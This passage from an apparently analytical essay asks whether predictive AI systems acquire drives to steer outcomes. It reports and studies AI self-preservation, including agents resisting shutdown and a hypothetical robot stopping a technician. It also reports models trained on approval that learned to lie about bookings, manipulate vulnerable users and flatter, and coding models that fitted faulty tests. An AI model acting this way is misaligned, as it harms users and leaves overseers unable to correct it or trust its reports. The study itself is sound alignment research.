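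Repeated retraining would usually be less dangerous than a search for predictable futures, because it doesn't look for the outcome that is easiest to predict. An example is a series of bank forecasters, each trained on the failures that followed the previous one's forecasts. The first forecast can still determine whether a bank fails, and no later training run would count this as an error.

Scientist AI's design would weaken the effect, because it records a published forecast as a predictor's output and treats its release as an intervention. A successor could therefore learn that a bank failed because its depositors read the forecast in the newspaper, rather than that such banks were weak all along. To do so, it needs a record of which forecasts people saw. A newspaper can keep one, but nobody can for the indirect channels that Kulveit and Hadshar describe, such as a way of thinking that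 spreads through schools.

Developers' own decisions could reopen the loop more directly. If a company compares two designs by how accurate their last predictors were in use, and builds the next predictor on the winner, it has selected a design for the consequences of its predictions. The plain rule would forbid this if it applied to the whole series of predictors, but a choice made between training runs looks like ordinary engineering. Bengio and colleagues' bound on dangerous predictors doesn't rule out this kind of selection, because it covers one predictor trained on one dataset. A developer could avoid the problem by training every new predictor only on data from before the first release, but those predictors would have no information about later events.

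## The case that drives come from a body that can fail

In active inference, an expectation that never changes can work as a want, but the theory leaves open where such expectations come from. Some neuroscientists and roboticists argue that they come from having a body that fails unless maintained. The human brain keeps body temperature near 37°C because animals whose temperature drifted too far died. On this view, prediction evolved to serve needs that organisms already had and doesn't create wants itself.

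### Regulation before prediction

Cells kept their chemistry within limits long before any animal had a brain. Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI*, describe acting on the world as extending this metabolic control into an animal's surroundings. Sweating when overheated and buying an umbrella before it rains both regulate the body, but buying the umbrella requires predicting the rain.

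Prediction helps because an animal that waits for a problem to appear may be too late to correct it. If it looked for a river only once it was dangerously dehydrated, it might die on the way. Biologists call regulation in advance allostasis. The brain also has to infer bodily states such as hunger from internal signals, much as it infers objects from light. Pezzulo and colleagues argue that these signals give an animal its first measure of good and bad outcomes. An animal has needs from the start, whereas developers usually add an AI system's goals later.

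Their simplest example is the worm *C. elegans*, which has fewer than 400 neurons. When researchers held a worm still and recorded 109 of its neurons, the activity still cycled through patterns that matched seven movements, such as crawling forward and turning. Pezzulo and colleagues treat this as a minimal world model that represents mostly the worm's own movements and very little of its surroundings. The recording shows that a nervous system can organise movement without a detailed picture of the world, but not whether the ability to organise movement evolved before such pictures did.

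*Generating meaning* (Pezzulo, Parr and colleagues, 2024) applies this account to AI. Brains and language models both learn generative models, but an animal must control the effects of its actions to survive, so its model has to capture those effects and is constantly tested against them. A language model learns passively from text that people wrote and selected. *Shared worlds, shared minds* (Pezzulo, Parr and Friston, 2025) says that such systems "have no intentions."

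These papers are mainly about understanding, and their claim about drives is harder to test. Pezzulo and colleagues accept that passive and active learning might lead to similar models of some things, such as space. They also say nobody yet knows which features of living things are essential to intelligence and which are accidents of evolution.

### Why a robot chassis is not enough

If needs are the source of drives, putting a predictor in a robot might change very little. Beaulieu and Kriegman (2023) argue in *Glamour muscles* that most robots have bodies only in a superficial sense. A robot can move its camera to change what it sees, which an image classifier can't do. They regard this as a gain in efficiency, because a stationary program could learn the same causes and effects from a large enough dataset. Engineers have decided in advance what either system can sense and do, so a robot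 with light sensors will never turn them into smoke detectors, even if that would be useful.

Organisms help to build and repair the bodies they act with. Beaulieu and Kriegman contrast them with a phone, which doesn't "care" whether anyone charges it. A programmer could make it beep more urgently as the battery ran down, but an empty battery does the phone no harm, and it will work just as well when someone plugs it in the next day.

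Wear and tear alone wouldn't give the phone a need either. Whirlpools and soufflés also fall apart, but nothing in them works to prevent it. Beaulieu and Kriegman therefore hold that a need requires both a real risk of breakdown and an organisation that resists it.

The closest thing proponents of this view have to a working example is a machine that the British cyberneticist Gordon Pask built in the 1950s. Pask grew metal circuits in a chemical solution, where many small controllers competed for the energy needed for growth. He gave energy only to controllers whose circuits responded to sound, so what the circuits could sense affected whether they kept growing. The circuits became sensitive to vibration, although none of their parts had been designed to detect it.

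By this standard, a program that can't move might be more embodied than a robot that walks and talks. The standard is very demanding, since a machine must develop new abilities as well as keep itself running. Researchers who build homeostatic learning agents use a less demanding standard.

### How a homeostatic learning agent works

Homeostasis is the regulation of internal conditions, such as temperature or blood sugar, within safe limits. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, describe how to build it into a system that learns from reward. The agent has several internal variables, each with a set point, which is its best value. Its drive, d, measures how far the variables are from their set points. If an action changes the internal state from H to H + K, the reward is

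r = d(H) − d(H + K).

The agent therefore earns a reward for anything that reduces its drive and a penalty for anything that increases it.

Suppose a simulated animal lacks 6 units of water and 8 units of food, and its drive is the straight-line distance to the set point, √(6² + 8²) = 10. Drinking 6 units of water would reduce the drive to 8, for a reward of 2. Eating 6 units of food would reduce it to about 6.3, for a reward of about 3.7, so the animal does better to eat first. If it had lacked only water, the same drink would have produced a reward of 6. Once the animal is full, another meal takes it past the set point and produces a negative reward.

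Such an agent can also learn to act before a need arises. In a simulation by Keramati and Gutkin, a bell rang before each spell of cold. At first, the simulated animal's temperature kept falling below its set point. With practice, the animal learned to shiver at the bell, warming itself in advance to offset the cold. This matches the control-first account, because the animal learned the bell's meaning only through its effect on temperature regulation.

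The simulation does not show that a fragile body creates a drive, because the programmers chose the set point. *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) proposes a similar method for machines, in which engineers would track variables such as energy, heat and motor strain, and reduce the reward when these left their safe range. But the same mathematics would work for the amount of dust on a floor. If an engineer set the ideal battery level at zero, the agent would learn to drain its battery.

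Natural selection removes animals with set points like that. A new machine has not gone through this selection, so its drives depend on what its designers wrote or what its training rewarded.

### From breakdown to keeping options open

In *The Contingencies of Physical Embodiment Allow for Open-Endedness and Care*, Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025) try to derive a drive from an agent's situation. They begin with two conditions from the philosopher Martin Heidegger. The first is that the agent is part of its environment, so events can alter its sensors, its actuators and the process that chooses its actions. For example, a robot's joints wear out, and heat can slow its processor.

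The second condition is that the agent drifts towards breakdown unless it spends energy to prevent this. Christov-Moore and colleagues describe breakdown as a terminal state, in which nothing the agent does has any effect and from which it can't return. To illustrate irreversibility, they compare taking the lid off a glass jar, which anyone can undo, with breaking the jar, which nobody can easily undo. Damage can also reduce the agent's ability to repair itself, since a robot with a broken arm may be unable to fix the arm.

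Christov-Moore and colleagues argue that an agent in this position must keep working to avoid terminal states, and they call this a homeostatic drive. But the agent needs the drive only if it is going to last. A robot vacuum cleaner could meet both conditions, lack the drive, and wear out, like Beaulieu and Kriegman's soufflé. Christov-Moore and colleagues point to evolution as evidence that the drive appears, and suggest that artificial evolution might produce it too. Their argument therefore explains which agents will still exist after a long time better than it predicts what drives a newly built machine will have.

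Christov-Moore and colleagues borrow Nietzsche's phrase "will to power" for the pursuit of control, and say any agent with a homeostatic drive needs some of it to survive. An agent in a terminal state has zero empowerment, because all its actions lead to the same result. An agent with many options is more likely to find a way to meet a need it didn't foresee. If a robot's usual charging station fails, it can look for power elsewhere if it is able to open doors and use any socket. Sometimes an agent has to give up control for a while to keep it in the long run, as an animal does when it sleeps.

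This argument resembles Bostrom's instrumental convergence, except that it starts from a need for upkeep instead of an arbitrary final goal. A meal can satisfy hunger, but the pursuit of options has no obvious stopping point, because no amount of control guarantees every future meal.

Christov-Moore and colleagues cite simulations of agents that try to keep their future actions and situations as varied as possible. The agents get no separate reward for surviving, but they avoid death because it would end that variety. When their energy is low they go straight to food, and otherwise they roam. The simulations support a link between survival and keeping options open, though in the other direction, since the preference for options is built in and survival follows from it.

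### From control to care

Christov-Moore and colleagues also argue that such agents may come to care for others. An agent that will eventually break down can extend its efforts beyond its own lifetime by helping others persist. Agents that share a world also affect each other's prospects, so each has a reason to consider how the others are doing.

This is the weakest step in the argument, because depending on someone is different from caring about them. A farmer can look after cattle well and still send them to slaughter. A robot that relies on a technician has a reason to keep her healthy and willing to repair it. For the same reason, it might try to stop her from leaving. If the robot learned to repair itself, it would lose its reason to look after her.

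In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Yoshida and Man (2025) tested whether homeostatic agents would learn to share food. They based their simulation on experiments with capuchin monkeys, which sometimes pass food through a mesh to a neighbour that has none. One agent, the possessor, could either eat or pass food to its partner, which could do nothing for itself. Each agent's energy was either high or low, and high energy had a 10% chance of becoming low at each step. The run ended if either agent's energy stayed low for ten steps in a row.

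The possessor's drive was about 0.05 when its own energy was high and 3.0 when it was low. Yoshida and Man compared four versions of the possessor, with 20 training runs of each. One responded only to its own energy. Another could also see its partner's energy. A third couldn't see it, but half of the partner's drive counted towards its own, so a hungry partner added about 1.5. The fourth had both features.

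Only the two versions with the shared drive learned to keep both agents fed. Seeing the partner's hunger did not help unless that hunger also counted as the possessor's own. A possessor with the shared drive but no view of its partner passed food very often, whether or not the partner needed it. A possessor with both the drive and the view was more likely to pass food when the partner's energy was low.

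In a harder version, the possessor had to carry food along a strip of five squares and infer its partner's energy from an outward expression. It learned to read these expressions by first learning how its own energy affected its own expression. Pairs survived for about 350 steps on average without the shared drive and about 2,150 with it. The average rose to about 2,600 if the possessor could also use its partner's expression to choose its actions, and to about 2,800 if it could instead use the energy level it had inferred from that expression.

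The result shows that a homeostatic agent can learn to help, but only when researchers put its partner's welfare into its reward. A fragile body and knowledge of the partner's need were not enough. Christov-Moore and colleagues cite this finding in a revised version of their paper as support for extending the self to include others. It supports their proposal that engineers should build in a link between the agent's welfare and that of others, but counts against the idea that shared vulnerability naturally leads to care.

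The experiment doesn't fully test that idea, however. The run ended for both agents if the partner starved, but the reward formula had no penalty for an early end. A well-fed possessor had no drive left to reduce, so it lost little when the run ended. With a heavy penalty, it might have fed its partner just to keep itself going. A homeostatic drive therefore need not make an agent try to keep running. An agent at its set point would have no reason to resist being switched off unless its design or training made shutdown count as a large deviation from that point.

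Christov-Moore and colleagues accept that an agent with a drive to persist might resist shutdown or correction. But they think a powerful agent with no stake in the world could be more dangerous. They also think a vulnerable agent might accept correction because it shared people's priorities, and they expect experience of irreversible loss to make agents cautious about drastic actions. However, permanent shutdown is also an irreversible loss for an agent that wants to persist, and caution could lead it to prevent shutdown first. *Shared worlds, shared minds* also warns that systems modelled on living things might pursue their own goals and be harder for people to oversee.

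### What the view predicts about predictors

If drives come only from needs, giving motors to a predictor without needs would not give it a drive to use the motors. Even with a trading account, a robot arm and live data on the results of its forecasts, the bank forecaster would have no reason to prefer one future to another. *Shared worlds, shared minds* describes a hypothetical digital sports coach that learns from experience which advice helps athletes most. The coach would act on the world through its advice, but losing a match would not endanger it.

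A machine that had to maintain itself would be different. Suppose the bank forecaster had to earn money for its own electricity, and its operators erased any version that ran out of money and copied those that survived. Versions that earned more would spread, whether by forecasting well or by frightening depositors into buying newspapers. These versions might come to protect their income and seek control over whatever threatened it.

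The section "The case that accuracy rewards steering" gives a counterexample to the first of these predictions, at least if "drive" includes steering. The forecaster in that example needs nothing, yet it ends up printing 0% or 100% when engineers keep whichever version makes the smallest errors after publication. Supporters of the embodied view could reply that this is only a habit produced by selection, because no outcome is good or bad for the program itself. That distinction may matter for deciding whether the program has wants, but the effect on depositors is the same either way.

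The prediction about self-maintaining machines also depends largely on the operators in the example selecting the survivors. If they ran a single version once, it might fail to pay its electricity bill and stop, without ever having tried to survive.

### When a task plays the part of a need

An assigned task could give a machine a reason to look after itself even if its body never wore out. Suppose engineers tell a planning robot to sort a warehouse by Friday. If its battery will run out on Wednesday, a good plan includes charging it. If a technician intends to switch the robot off on Thursday, a plan aimed only at finishing might include stopping her. The robot doesn't need a set point for its own survival to make such plans, because it can't sort boxes when it is off.

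Beaulieu and Kriegman's phone example doesn't answer this objection, because the phone has no plans that charging would serve. They argue that a machine takes account of energy only if its design makes energy relevant. A planner may meet that condition without being designed specifically to track energy. If its world model shows that an empty battery would stop the sorting, it doesn't have to be told separately that batteries matter.

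Homeostatic learning gives the reply some support. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin mention a proposal that people's financial goals work as set points, so that a shortfall of money motivates them much as a shortfall of food does. An engineer could likewise make a sorted warehouse a robot's set point, with each misplaced box as a deviation. The robot would then have a drive in the formal sense, even though the condition it regulated was outside its body.

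A task and a bodily need can still lead to different behaviour. Beaulieu and Kriegman suggest making a machine's upkeep depend on serving people, much as an employee's living depends on doing a job. That machine would work in order to survive. The warehouse robot would keep itself running only to get the sorting done, so it would have no reason to resist being replaced by a newer robot that could finish sooner, or to keep itself charged after Friday. But an instruction to keep the warehouse sorted forever would give it a lasting reason to stay charged.

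Whether a predictor has a reason to keep itself running depends largely on how long its task lasts. A bank's forecasting system that optimises only today's forecast has finished its task once it prints the figure, so being switched off tomorrow would not affect its performance. A system that optimises its long-run accuracy would have a reason to keep itself running, even if it had no body to maintain.

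## Experiments on when training rewards influence

Researchers can test whether training rewards influence by giving a learner a way to make its own task easier and seeing whether it learns to use it. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) ran the first controlled test of this kind in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. Auto-induced distributional shift occurs when a system's outputs change the mix of inputs it later receives. *When Predictions Shape Reality* calls this shift performative drift. For example, a news site that promotes inflammatory articles may drive away moderate readers, and those who stay may be easier to predict.

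Such a shift can be the purpose of a system, as with a device that warns drivers of collisions. Krueger and colleagues looked for shifts that improve a system's score in a way its designers did not intend.

In their terms, an incentive is present if a behaviour would improve the learner's score. It is revealed if, given enough capacity and training, the learner would pick up the behaviour more often than chance, and hidden if it would not. The learner pursues the incentive if it behaves that way. For example, a model would score better if it memorised the answers to its final test, but engineers hide this incentive by keeping the test out of the training data.

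A learner may also fail to pursue a revealed incentive, perhaps because it can't work out which articles drive readers away. Good behaviour in a complicated setting therefore doesn't show that an incentive is hidden. Krueger and colleagues made their tests so simple that a learner would almost certainly pursue any incentive that training revealed.

### Two small tests

In the supervised test, a learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers, A and B. Both average zero, so the intended prediction for each is zero. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for B, A will be exactly zero on the next step, so the learner can predict it perfectly.

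The score is squared error. If A and B each normally have a variance of 1, a learner that always predicts zero for both has an expected total error of 2. A learner that always predicts 0.6 for B has an expected error of 1.36 for B and none for A. The second learner predicts B less accurately on every step but has a lower expected total error.

The other test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which the learner plays against its own previous move. Its reward depends on both moves:

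| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more on the current step but lowers the reward on the next step by a full point. Krueger and colleagues set the learner to maximise only its immediate reward, so it should always defect. Cooperation counts as a failure in this test because it means the learner is giving up reward now to improve the situation it will face later.

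Learners trained the ordinary way passed both tests almost every time. The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many learners side by side. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst-scoring 20% with copies of the best-scoring 20% and slightly varies settings such as how fast each one learns. Between replacements, the learners trained exactly as before, on the same score.

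With this addition, learners often failed both tests. Failures were more common with larger populations (up to 1,000 learners) and shorter intervals. A large population is more likely to contain an unusual learner that gives up some accuracy now for an easier task later, and short intervals give the procedure more chances to copy it.

### Why selection reveals what gradient descent hides

Gradient descent, the usual way to train a neural network, calculates how a small change in each prediction would have changed the error on the observed numbers. For B, this calculation always pushes the average prediction towards zero. It leaves out the effect of B's prediction on the next value of A, because that value arrives later as data. Repeated retraining leaves the bank forecaster at 50% for the same reason.

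Selection compares only the scores, so a learner with a small error because it made A predictable is copied just as readily as one that predicted well. Population-based training also copies the learner's internal settings, so the copies directly inherit its habit of influencing A.

None of this requires planning or wants, since the only things a learner can adjust in the supervised test are its two predictions.

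Selection also produced some cooperation when it acted after every step, even though each score then covered only one step. Krueger and colleagues suggest that this was due to a correlation between a learner's current and previous actions. A learner that is cooperating now probably also cooperated on the previous step, so its current reward already includes the benefit. A learner that always cooperates earns 0 on each step, while one that always defects earns −0.5, so selecting on current rewards favours the cooperator.

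They ran two more experiments to separate the effect of this correlation from that of scoring over a longer period. In one, they replaced the copying with an algorithm that adjusted learners according to their total reward over an interval. The learners then cooperated only if the interval was longer than one step.

The other experiment used Q-learning, with no selection between learners. This method keeps an average of the reward that has followed each action and usually takes the action with the higher average. If the previous move were equally likely to be cooperation or defection, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −0.5. But a learner that seldom changes its move mostly cooperates after cooperating, for a reward of 0, and defects after defecting, for −0.5. The averages can then stay close, and the learner may keep cooperating.

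The learner cooperated 80–90% of the time in three of the first five runs, and it failed the test in 10 of 30 runs overall. Krueger and colleagues got this result only by giving the learner an artificial memory of a badly rewarded defection and setting its previous move to cooperation. Without such a start, it always learned to defect. The experiment shows that this kind of failure can happen without selection, but gives little evidence of how often it would.

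### A simulated news site

Krueger and colleagues also built a simulated news site with ten types of reader and ten types of article. A small neural network learned to predict which type of article each visitor would click, and the site put an article of the predicted type at the top of the page. Readers of the visitor's type then became more interested in such articles, and more or less likely to return depending on how much they liked what they had seen.

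Readers changed in this simulation regardless of how the network was trained. To test whether selecting networks for accuracy would make readers change more, the researchers ran 20 trials with 20 learners each, with and without selection every ten steps.

With selection, accuracy rose faster, the readership and its interests changed faster, and interests changed more overall. Among equally accurate learners, selection was associated with more change than ordinary training above about 60% accuracy and less change below it, which suggests that only fairly capable learners could exploit their influence. This pattern held only if the readership started out evenly mixed and its make-up changed faster than its interests, so the 60% figure probably doesn't apply more widely.

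This experiment bears directly on the argument that rewarding accurate prediction also rewards steering. The networks were trained only to predict clicks and selected only for accuracy, yet the readers changed more than they did under ordinary training.

Krueger and colleagues tried to remove the incentive by context swapping, which rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment. If a learner makes the next step easier, the benefit goes to the learner that takes its place. Hudson's zero-sum scoring uses a similar principle, since a forecaster gains nothing from a change that helps its rivals equally.

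Context swapping reduced failures in both small tests to nearly the level of ordinary training. The main exception was a population of ten learners with selection after every step, which still cooperated up to 20% of the time. In the news simulation, swapping had no clear effect on how much readers changed when there was selection, and it hampered learning when there was none. The researchers think this was because the simulated readerships grew different from one another, so good predictions for one were poor predictions for the next. Real deployments would have the same problem, since a newspaper doesn't have identical groups of readers to swap between.

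### Language models that learn from approval

Later experiments have used much larger systems, but most reward approval instead of accuracy. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained an 8-billion-parameter language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models playing the users. The model began with safety training and behaved well in most test conversations.

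Within a few rounds of training, the model had learned to get good ratings in harmful ways. When a flight booking failed, it told the user that the booking had succeeded. It also encouraged users to take drugs or steal when they wanted encouragement.

The model's behaviour with undecided users comes closest to steering. These users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and then decided. The researchers had arranged for those who tried it to enjoy it and rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks because this led far more users to make the harmful choice, which raised its later ratings.

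In another version, only 2% of users would reward harmful advice about their personal problems. The model learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and encouraged them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Its scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language hardly changed, so those tests would not have revealed the problem.

Williams and colleagues then tried to prevent the behaviour. Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data had little effect, even when they made up 75% of it. Using another model to remove harmful conversations worked better, but in the booking task the trained model still manipulated users. Instead of lying about bookings, it suggested that the user might not want to travel.

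Training on approval can also reward influence over people who never talk to the model. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two 8-billion-parameter models to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. Audiences of 20 simulated people with different personalities chose between two versions of each message, and the models trained on the version that most of the audience preferred. In some runs, the models also learned to predict what each person would think of the messages.

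The trained models usually became more persuasive. A Qwen model won 57.5% of social media contests against its untrained version, while the share of its posts that contained disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. Across both models, both training methods and five kinds of harmful content, harm increased in 18 of 20 comparisons. In the two exceptions, the Llama model's social media posts became more popular while fewer of them contained disinformation. Influence and dishonesty therefore often rose together in these experiments, but gaining influence didn't require more dishonesty.

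El and Zou showed product descriptions to real people, who preferred the trained Llama model's version in 520 of 925 cases (56%). Learning to predict the audience's thoughts also made the models slightly more persuasive on average. But those models were training on the winning messages at the same time, so this doesn't show that prediction alone would have made them persuasive.

### Training on real users

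Meta has run a similar experiment on its chatbot's users. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a model to predict whether a reply would receive a "Love" reaction, a heart users can add to a message. They then trained a 70-billion-parameter chatbot using this model's predictions as a reward, alongside separate rewards for helpfulness and safety.

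One experiment tested three versions of a model on real users, with at least a million prompts each. Compared with the version that had no reward for Love reactions, a small reward raised their rate by 9.7% and a larger one raised it by 28%, from about 0.10% of replies to 0.128%.

The chatbot became more cheerful, but it also learned to say goodbye more often. Users often leave a heart at the end of a conversation, and replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. In the version with the larger reward, the share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%. That version sometimes ended conversations for no reason and asked about half as many follow-up questions.

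The model that predicted hearts was trained on a million past examples, and nothing in its training rewarded it for changing how users behaved. The chatbot acquired that incentive when the researchers trained it to raise the model's forecasts. A predictor can therefore help produce a system that influences people even when its own training doesn't reward influence.

Companies also select between finished versions, much as population-based training does. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an April 2025 update to GPT-4o added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Some expert testers thought the new version's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users in a small trial seemed to like it. The model flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions, and OpenAI began to withdraw it within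 days.

This is OpenAI's account of its own mistake, not a controlled experiment. The update combined several changes, which OpenAI thinks together weakened a reward that had limited flattery. Still, the case shows selection for approval happening outside the training run.

### Feedback while a model is in use

A system can adapt to feedback during a task without further training. *COBALT* (2026) examined language models that write a program, see the results of some tests, and revise the program over several rounds. When the researchers made some of the tests wrong, even the latest models often changed their programs to satisfy the faulty tests, departing from the task's requirements. Including faulty tests in training reduced this behaviour but did not eliminate it.

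The objective was task success, and the models could change only their own code, not the tests. They fitted their answers to bad feedback without influencing its source. The result therefore doesn't show that a closed loop gives a predictor an incentive to influence what it predicts.

### Pretraining on text about AI

What earlier text says about AI can also shape a language model. This is one of the channels in Kulveit and Hadshar's account of how models and the world might come to resemble each other. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this effect by training four 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. Each learned to predict about 550 billion tokens, or pieces of text, and the models differed only in the text about AI in their training data.

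The researchers trained one of the four language models on ordinary web text and another on web text with most discussion of AI removed. They trained the remaining two on ordinary text plus extra documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behaved either badly or well when the stakes were high. Other language models wrote these documents, in forms ranging from research papers to film summaries.

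The researchers then asked each model what an AI assistant would do in 4,174 situations. Each question offered an acceptable action and a harmful one that would serve many possible goals, such as avoiding shutdown or acquiring resources. The extra documents described situations like those in 2,671 of the questions, but not the other 1,503. The models chose the harmful action at these rates:

| Text about AI in the training data | Questions that matched the extra documents | Other questions |
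|---|---|---|
| Extra documents about AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

A model choosing at random would pick the harmful action half the time, so the top two rows don't show a strong preference for it. The documents about good behaviour had the clearest effect, which persisted after the models were trained as chat assistants. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the assistant trained on those documents chose the harmful action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one trained on ordinary text.

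The models in the table learned by predicting text, including some multiple-choice questions that accustomed them to the format. The experiment supports one step in Kulveit and Hadshar's loop, in which text from earlier models changes how later ones behave. It did not test whether training rewards influence, because the researchers chose the documents and no model's score depended on what its answers caused. It therefore does not show that the loop favours models whose text has more influence.

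That link may be easy to break. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) gave models of up to about 110 billion parameters many documents about how to assign crews to trading ships. One set described dispatchers who followed a charter of fair rules, and another described dispatchers who maximised profit. The researchers then trained the models on 8,192 examples in which both approaches led to the same choice. When the approaches later conflicted, the largest model followed the charter 90% of the time if its documents had described the charter.

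The researchers then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that clearly favoured profit. The model followed the charter only 13% of the time, although it still endorsed the charter in conversation. In a smaller model, reinforcement learning on the ambiguous task also removed most of the documents' effect when the model answered without first reasoning in writing. If this holds more widely, the text that a model inherits from earlier models may matter less than a small amount of later training.

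### Large models rewarded for accurate forecasts

Several groups now use reinforcement learning to train large models to forecast, with accuracy as the reward. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on squared error, the same score as in the bank example. The outcomes were already known, so the model's forecasts couldn't affect them.

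*Future-as-Label* (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter model with the logarithmic scoring rule. The model makes four forecasts of each event, and training favours those that score better than the average of the four. Like Hudson's zero-sum scoring, this comparison should remove part of the incentive to steer outcomes. But if one of the forecasts were published and moved the outcome closer to its prediction, it could still score better than the other three.

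The system closest to the bank forecaster trains every day on events that have just happened. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the models receive about 500 questions each evening, search the web and estimate the chance of each event. The system looks up the answers the next evening and rewards the models accordingly. Three models became more accurate and better calibrated over successive rounds.

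Here a large model does learn from what happens after it makes a forecast. But one example question is about the next day's temperature in Dallas, which no forecast can change. Other questions might concern events that people can influence, but a forecast could affect those events only if these people saw it and acted on it. Better accuracy on such questions is therefore evidence that the model learned to forecast events, not that it learned to steer them.

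So far, experiments have shown training to reward influence in two main setups. One selects between small predictors by how accurate they are after their outputs have taken effect. The other trains language models on approval, including approval from real users. Hudson's small forecasting models also learned to steer when training accounted for how their forecasts affected a decision. In Krueger and colleagues' tests, gradient descent on the outcomes as they arrived did not reward influence.

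No published experiment appears to have tested a large model that was trained purely to predict and whose forecasts could change the outcomes. Researchers could run one by adding simulated people who react to forecasts, such as bank depositors, to a system like *FutureWorld*. They could then compare a model trained on the resulting outcomes with one selected from several versions for its accuracy on those outcomes, and check whether either began to favour forecasts that made the banks easier to predict.

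## What happens when predictive systems are given ways to act

Engineers have connected predictive systems to robot arms, simulated bodies and software tools, so we can check whether being able to act gives a system a reason to act. In the clearest cases, the system pursued only the goals its designers had given it as a picture, a reward or an instruction. Language-model agents are harder to interpret, because some appear to protect themselves without being asked to.

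### How a system discovers its own influence

A system has to detect its influence before it can use it. The biologist Erich von Holst pointed out that a hand feels much the same movement when it shakes a branch as when it rests on a branch moving in the wind. He used "reafference" for sensations that an animal causes itself and "exafference" for sensations with an outside cause.

*Disentangling Reafferent Effects by Doing Nothing* (Wilkins and Stathis, 2023) describes an early experiment in which two researchers put a fly inside a striped cylinder. When they rotated the cylinder, the fly turned to steady itself. When the fly turned on its own in a still cylinder, the stripes crossed its eyes in the same way, but it made no correction. The researchers then rotated the fly's head by 180 degrees, which swapped its eyes. After that, the fly overcorrected whenever it moved, and it began to spin.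 It had apparently been cancelling out the change it expected from its own movement, and the cancellation now worked in the wrong direction.

Engineers often teach a robot the effects of its own actions by training it where nothing else changes. In one project, a two-legged robot learned to walk on a flat floor. Its model of its own movements also included the effect of gravity, so it would have stumbled on Mars, where gravity is weaker.

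Wilkins and Stathis instead compare acting with doing nothing. If x is what the agent observes now, a is an action and ∅ means doing nothing, the self-caused effect is

δ(a | x) = E[X′(a) | x] − E[X′(∅) | x],

where X′ is the next observation and E is an average. A single network learns to predict the total change after each action, including the null action. Subtracting the prediction for doing nothing leaves the agent's own contribution.

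For the bank forecaster, doing nothing means printing no forecast. Suppose the bank has a 10% chance of failing if the newspaper prints nothing, and a 50% chance if it prints a forecast of 50%. Printing the forecast raises the chance of failure by 40 percentage points. To learn this reliably, the program would need data from some days when the newspaper printed nothing.

The method worked in three simulated settings. In one, the network separated the pushes on a cart from the pull of gravity on a pole balanced on it. In the video game Freeway, it separated the movement of a chicken from that of the passing cars without being told which pixels were the chicken. In the third, it distinguished turning its own view from being turned by the platform it stood on, even when the two movements cancelled out.

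The method assumes that the agent's actions don't affect outside changes. It also measures effects only on the next observation, so it would miss depositors who took a week to react. But the Freeway result still shows that a system can learn what it controls without seeking to control it. The network's training rewarded accurate predictions and did not reward getting the chicken across the road.

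Babies seem to use their influence once they find it. In the late 1960s, the psychologist Carolyn Rovee-Collier began running experiments in which a ribbon connected a baby's ankle to a mobile above the crib. She first measured how often the baby kicked when kicking did not move the mobile. Then she connected the ribbon so that harder kicks moved the mobile more. Babies a few months old soon kicked much more often. Later studies usually counted a baby as having learned if it kicked at least one and a half times as often as it had at the start. Kicking did not rise in the same way when the experimenter moved the mobile regardless of what the baby did.

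Aliza Sloan, Nancy Jones and Scott Kelso repeated the experiment with babies of three to four months and published their results in 2023. They used motion capture to record the baby and the mobile. In some babies, movement increased in a sudden burst, which the researchers interpret as the moment of discovery. They think pauses matter too, because the mobile stops when the baby stops. The baby can then compare what happens when it moves with what happens when it doesn't, as the network does using the null action.

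These experiments don't show that babies develop a drive to influence things by discovering that they can. Rovee-Collier treated the mobile's movement as a reward, so her explanation depends on babies already liking to watch things move. They may also like making things happen, and either preference could have existed before researchers tied on the ribbon.

### A video predictor with a robot arm

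The separation between prediction and goals is easiest to see in robots that plan with a world model. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta built such a world model in two stages. In the first, a model learned from more than a million hours of internet video by predicting compressed descriptions of patches that the researchers had hidden in each clip. Predicting descriptions instead of pixels let the model ignore unpredictable details, such as the position of every blade of grass.

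Internet video rarely comes with data on the exact movements behind what it shows. In the second stage, the researchers therefore trained a smaller predictor on less than 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm that people had operated by remote control. This model learned to predict what the camera would show after a given movement. The recordings included both successes and failures, and were not labeled by outcome or by the operator's goal.

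The result was a world model that could work out the consequences of an action but had no basis for preferring any of them. That came from a photograph of the desired result. For each possible sequence of movements â, the planner calculates

‖P(â; s, z) − z_g‖₁.

Here z describes the current camera image, s is the position of the arm, and P is the predicted description of the scene after the movements. z_g describes the photograph, and the bars denote the sum of the absolute differences between P and z_g. The planner tries 800 candidates, generates new ones close to the best, and repeats this ten times. The arm then makes one movement, and the planner starts again with a new camera image. Choosing each movement takes about 16 seconds.

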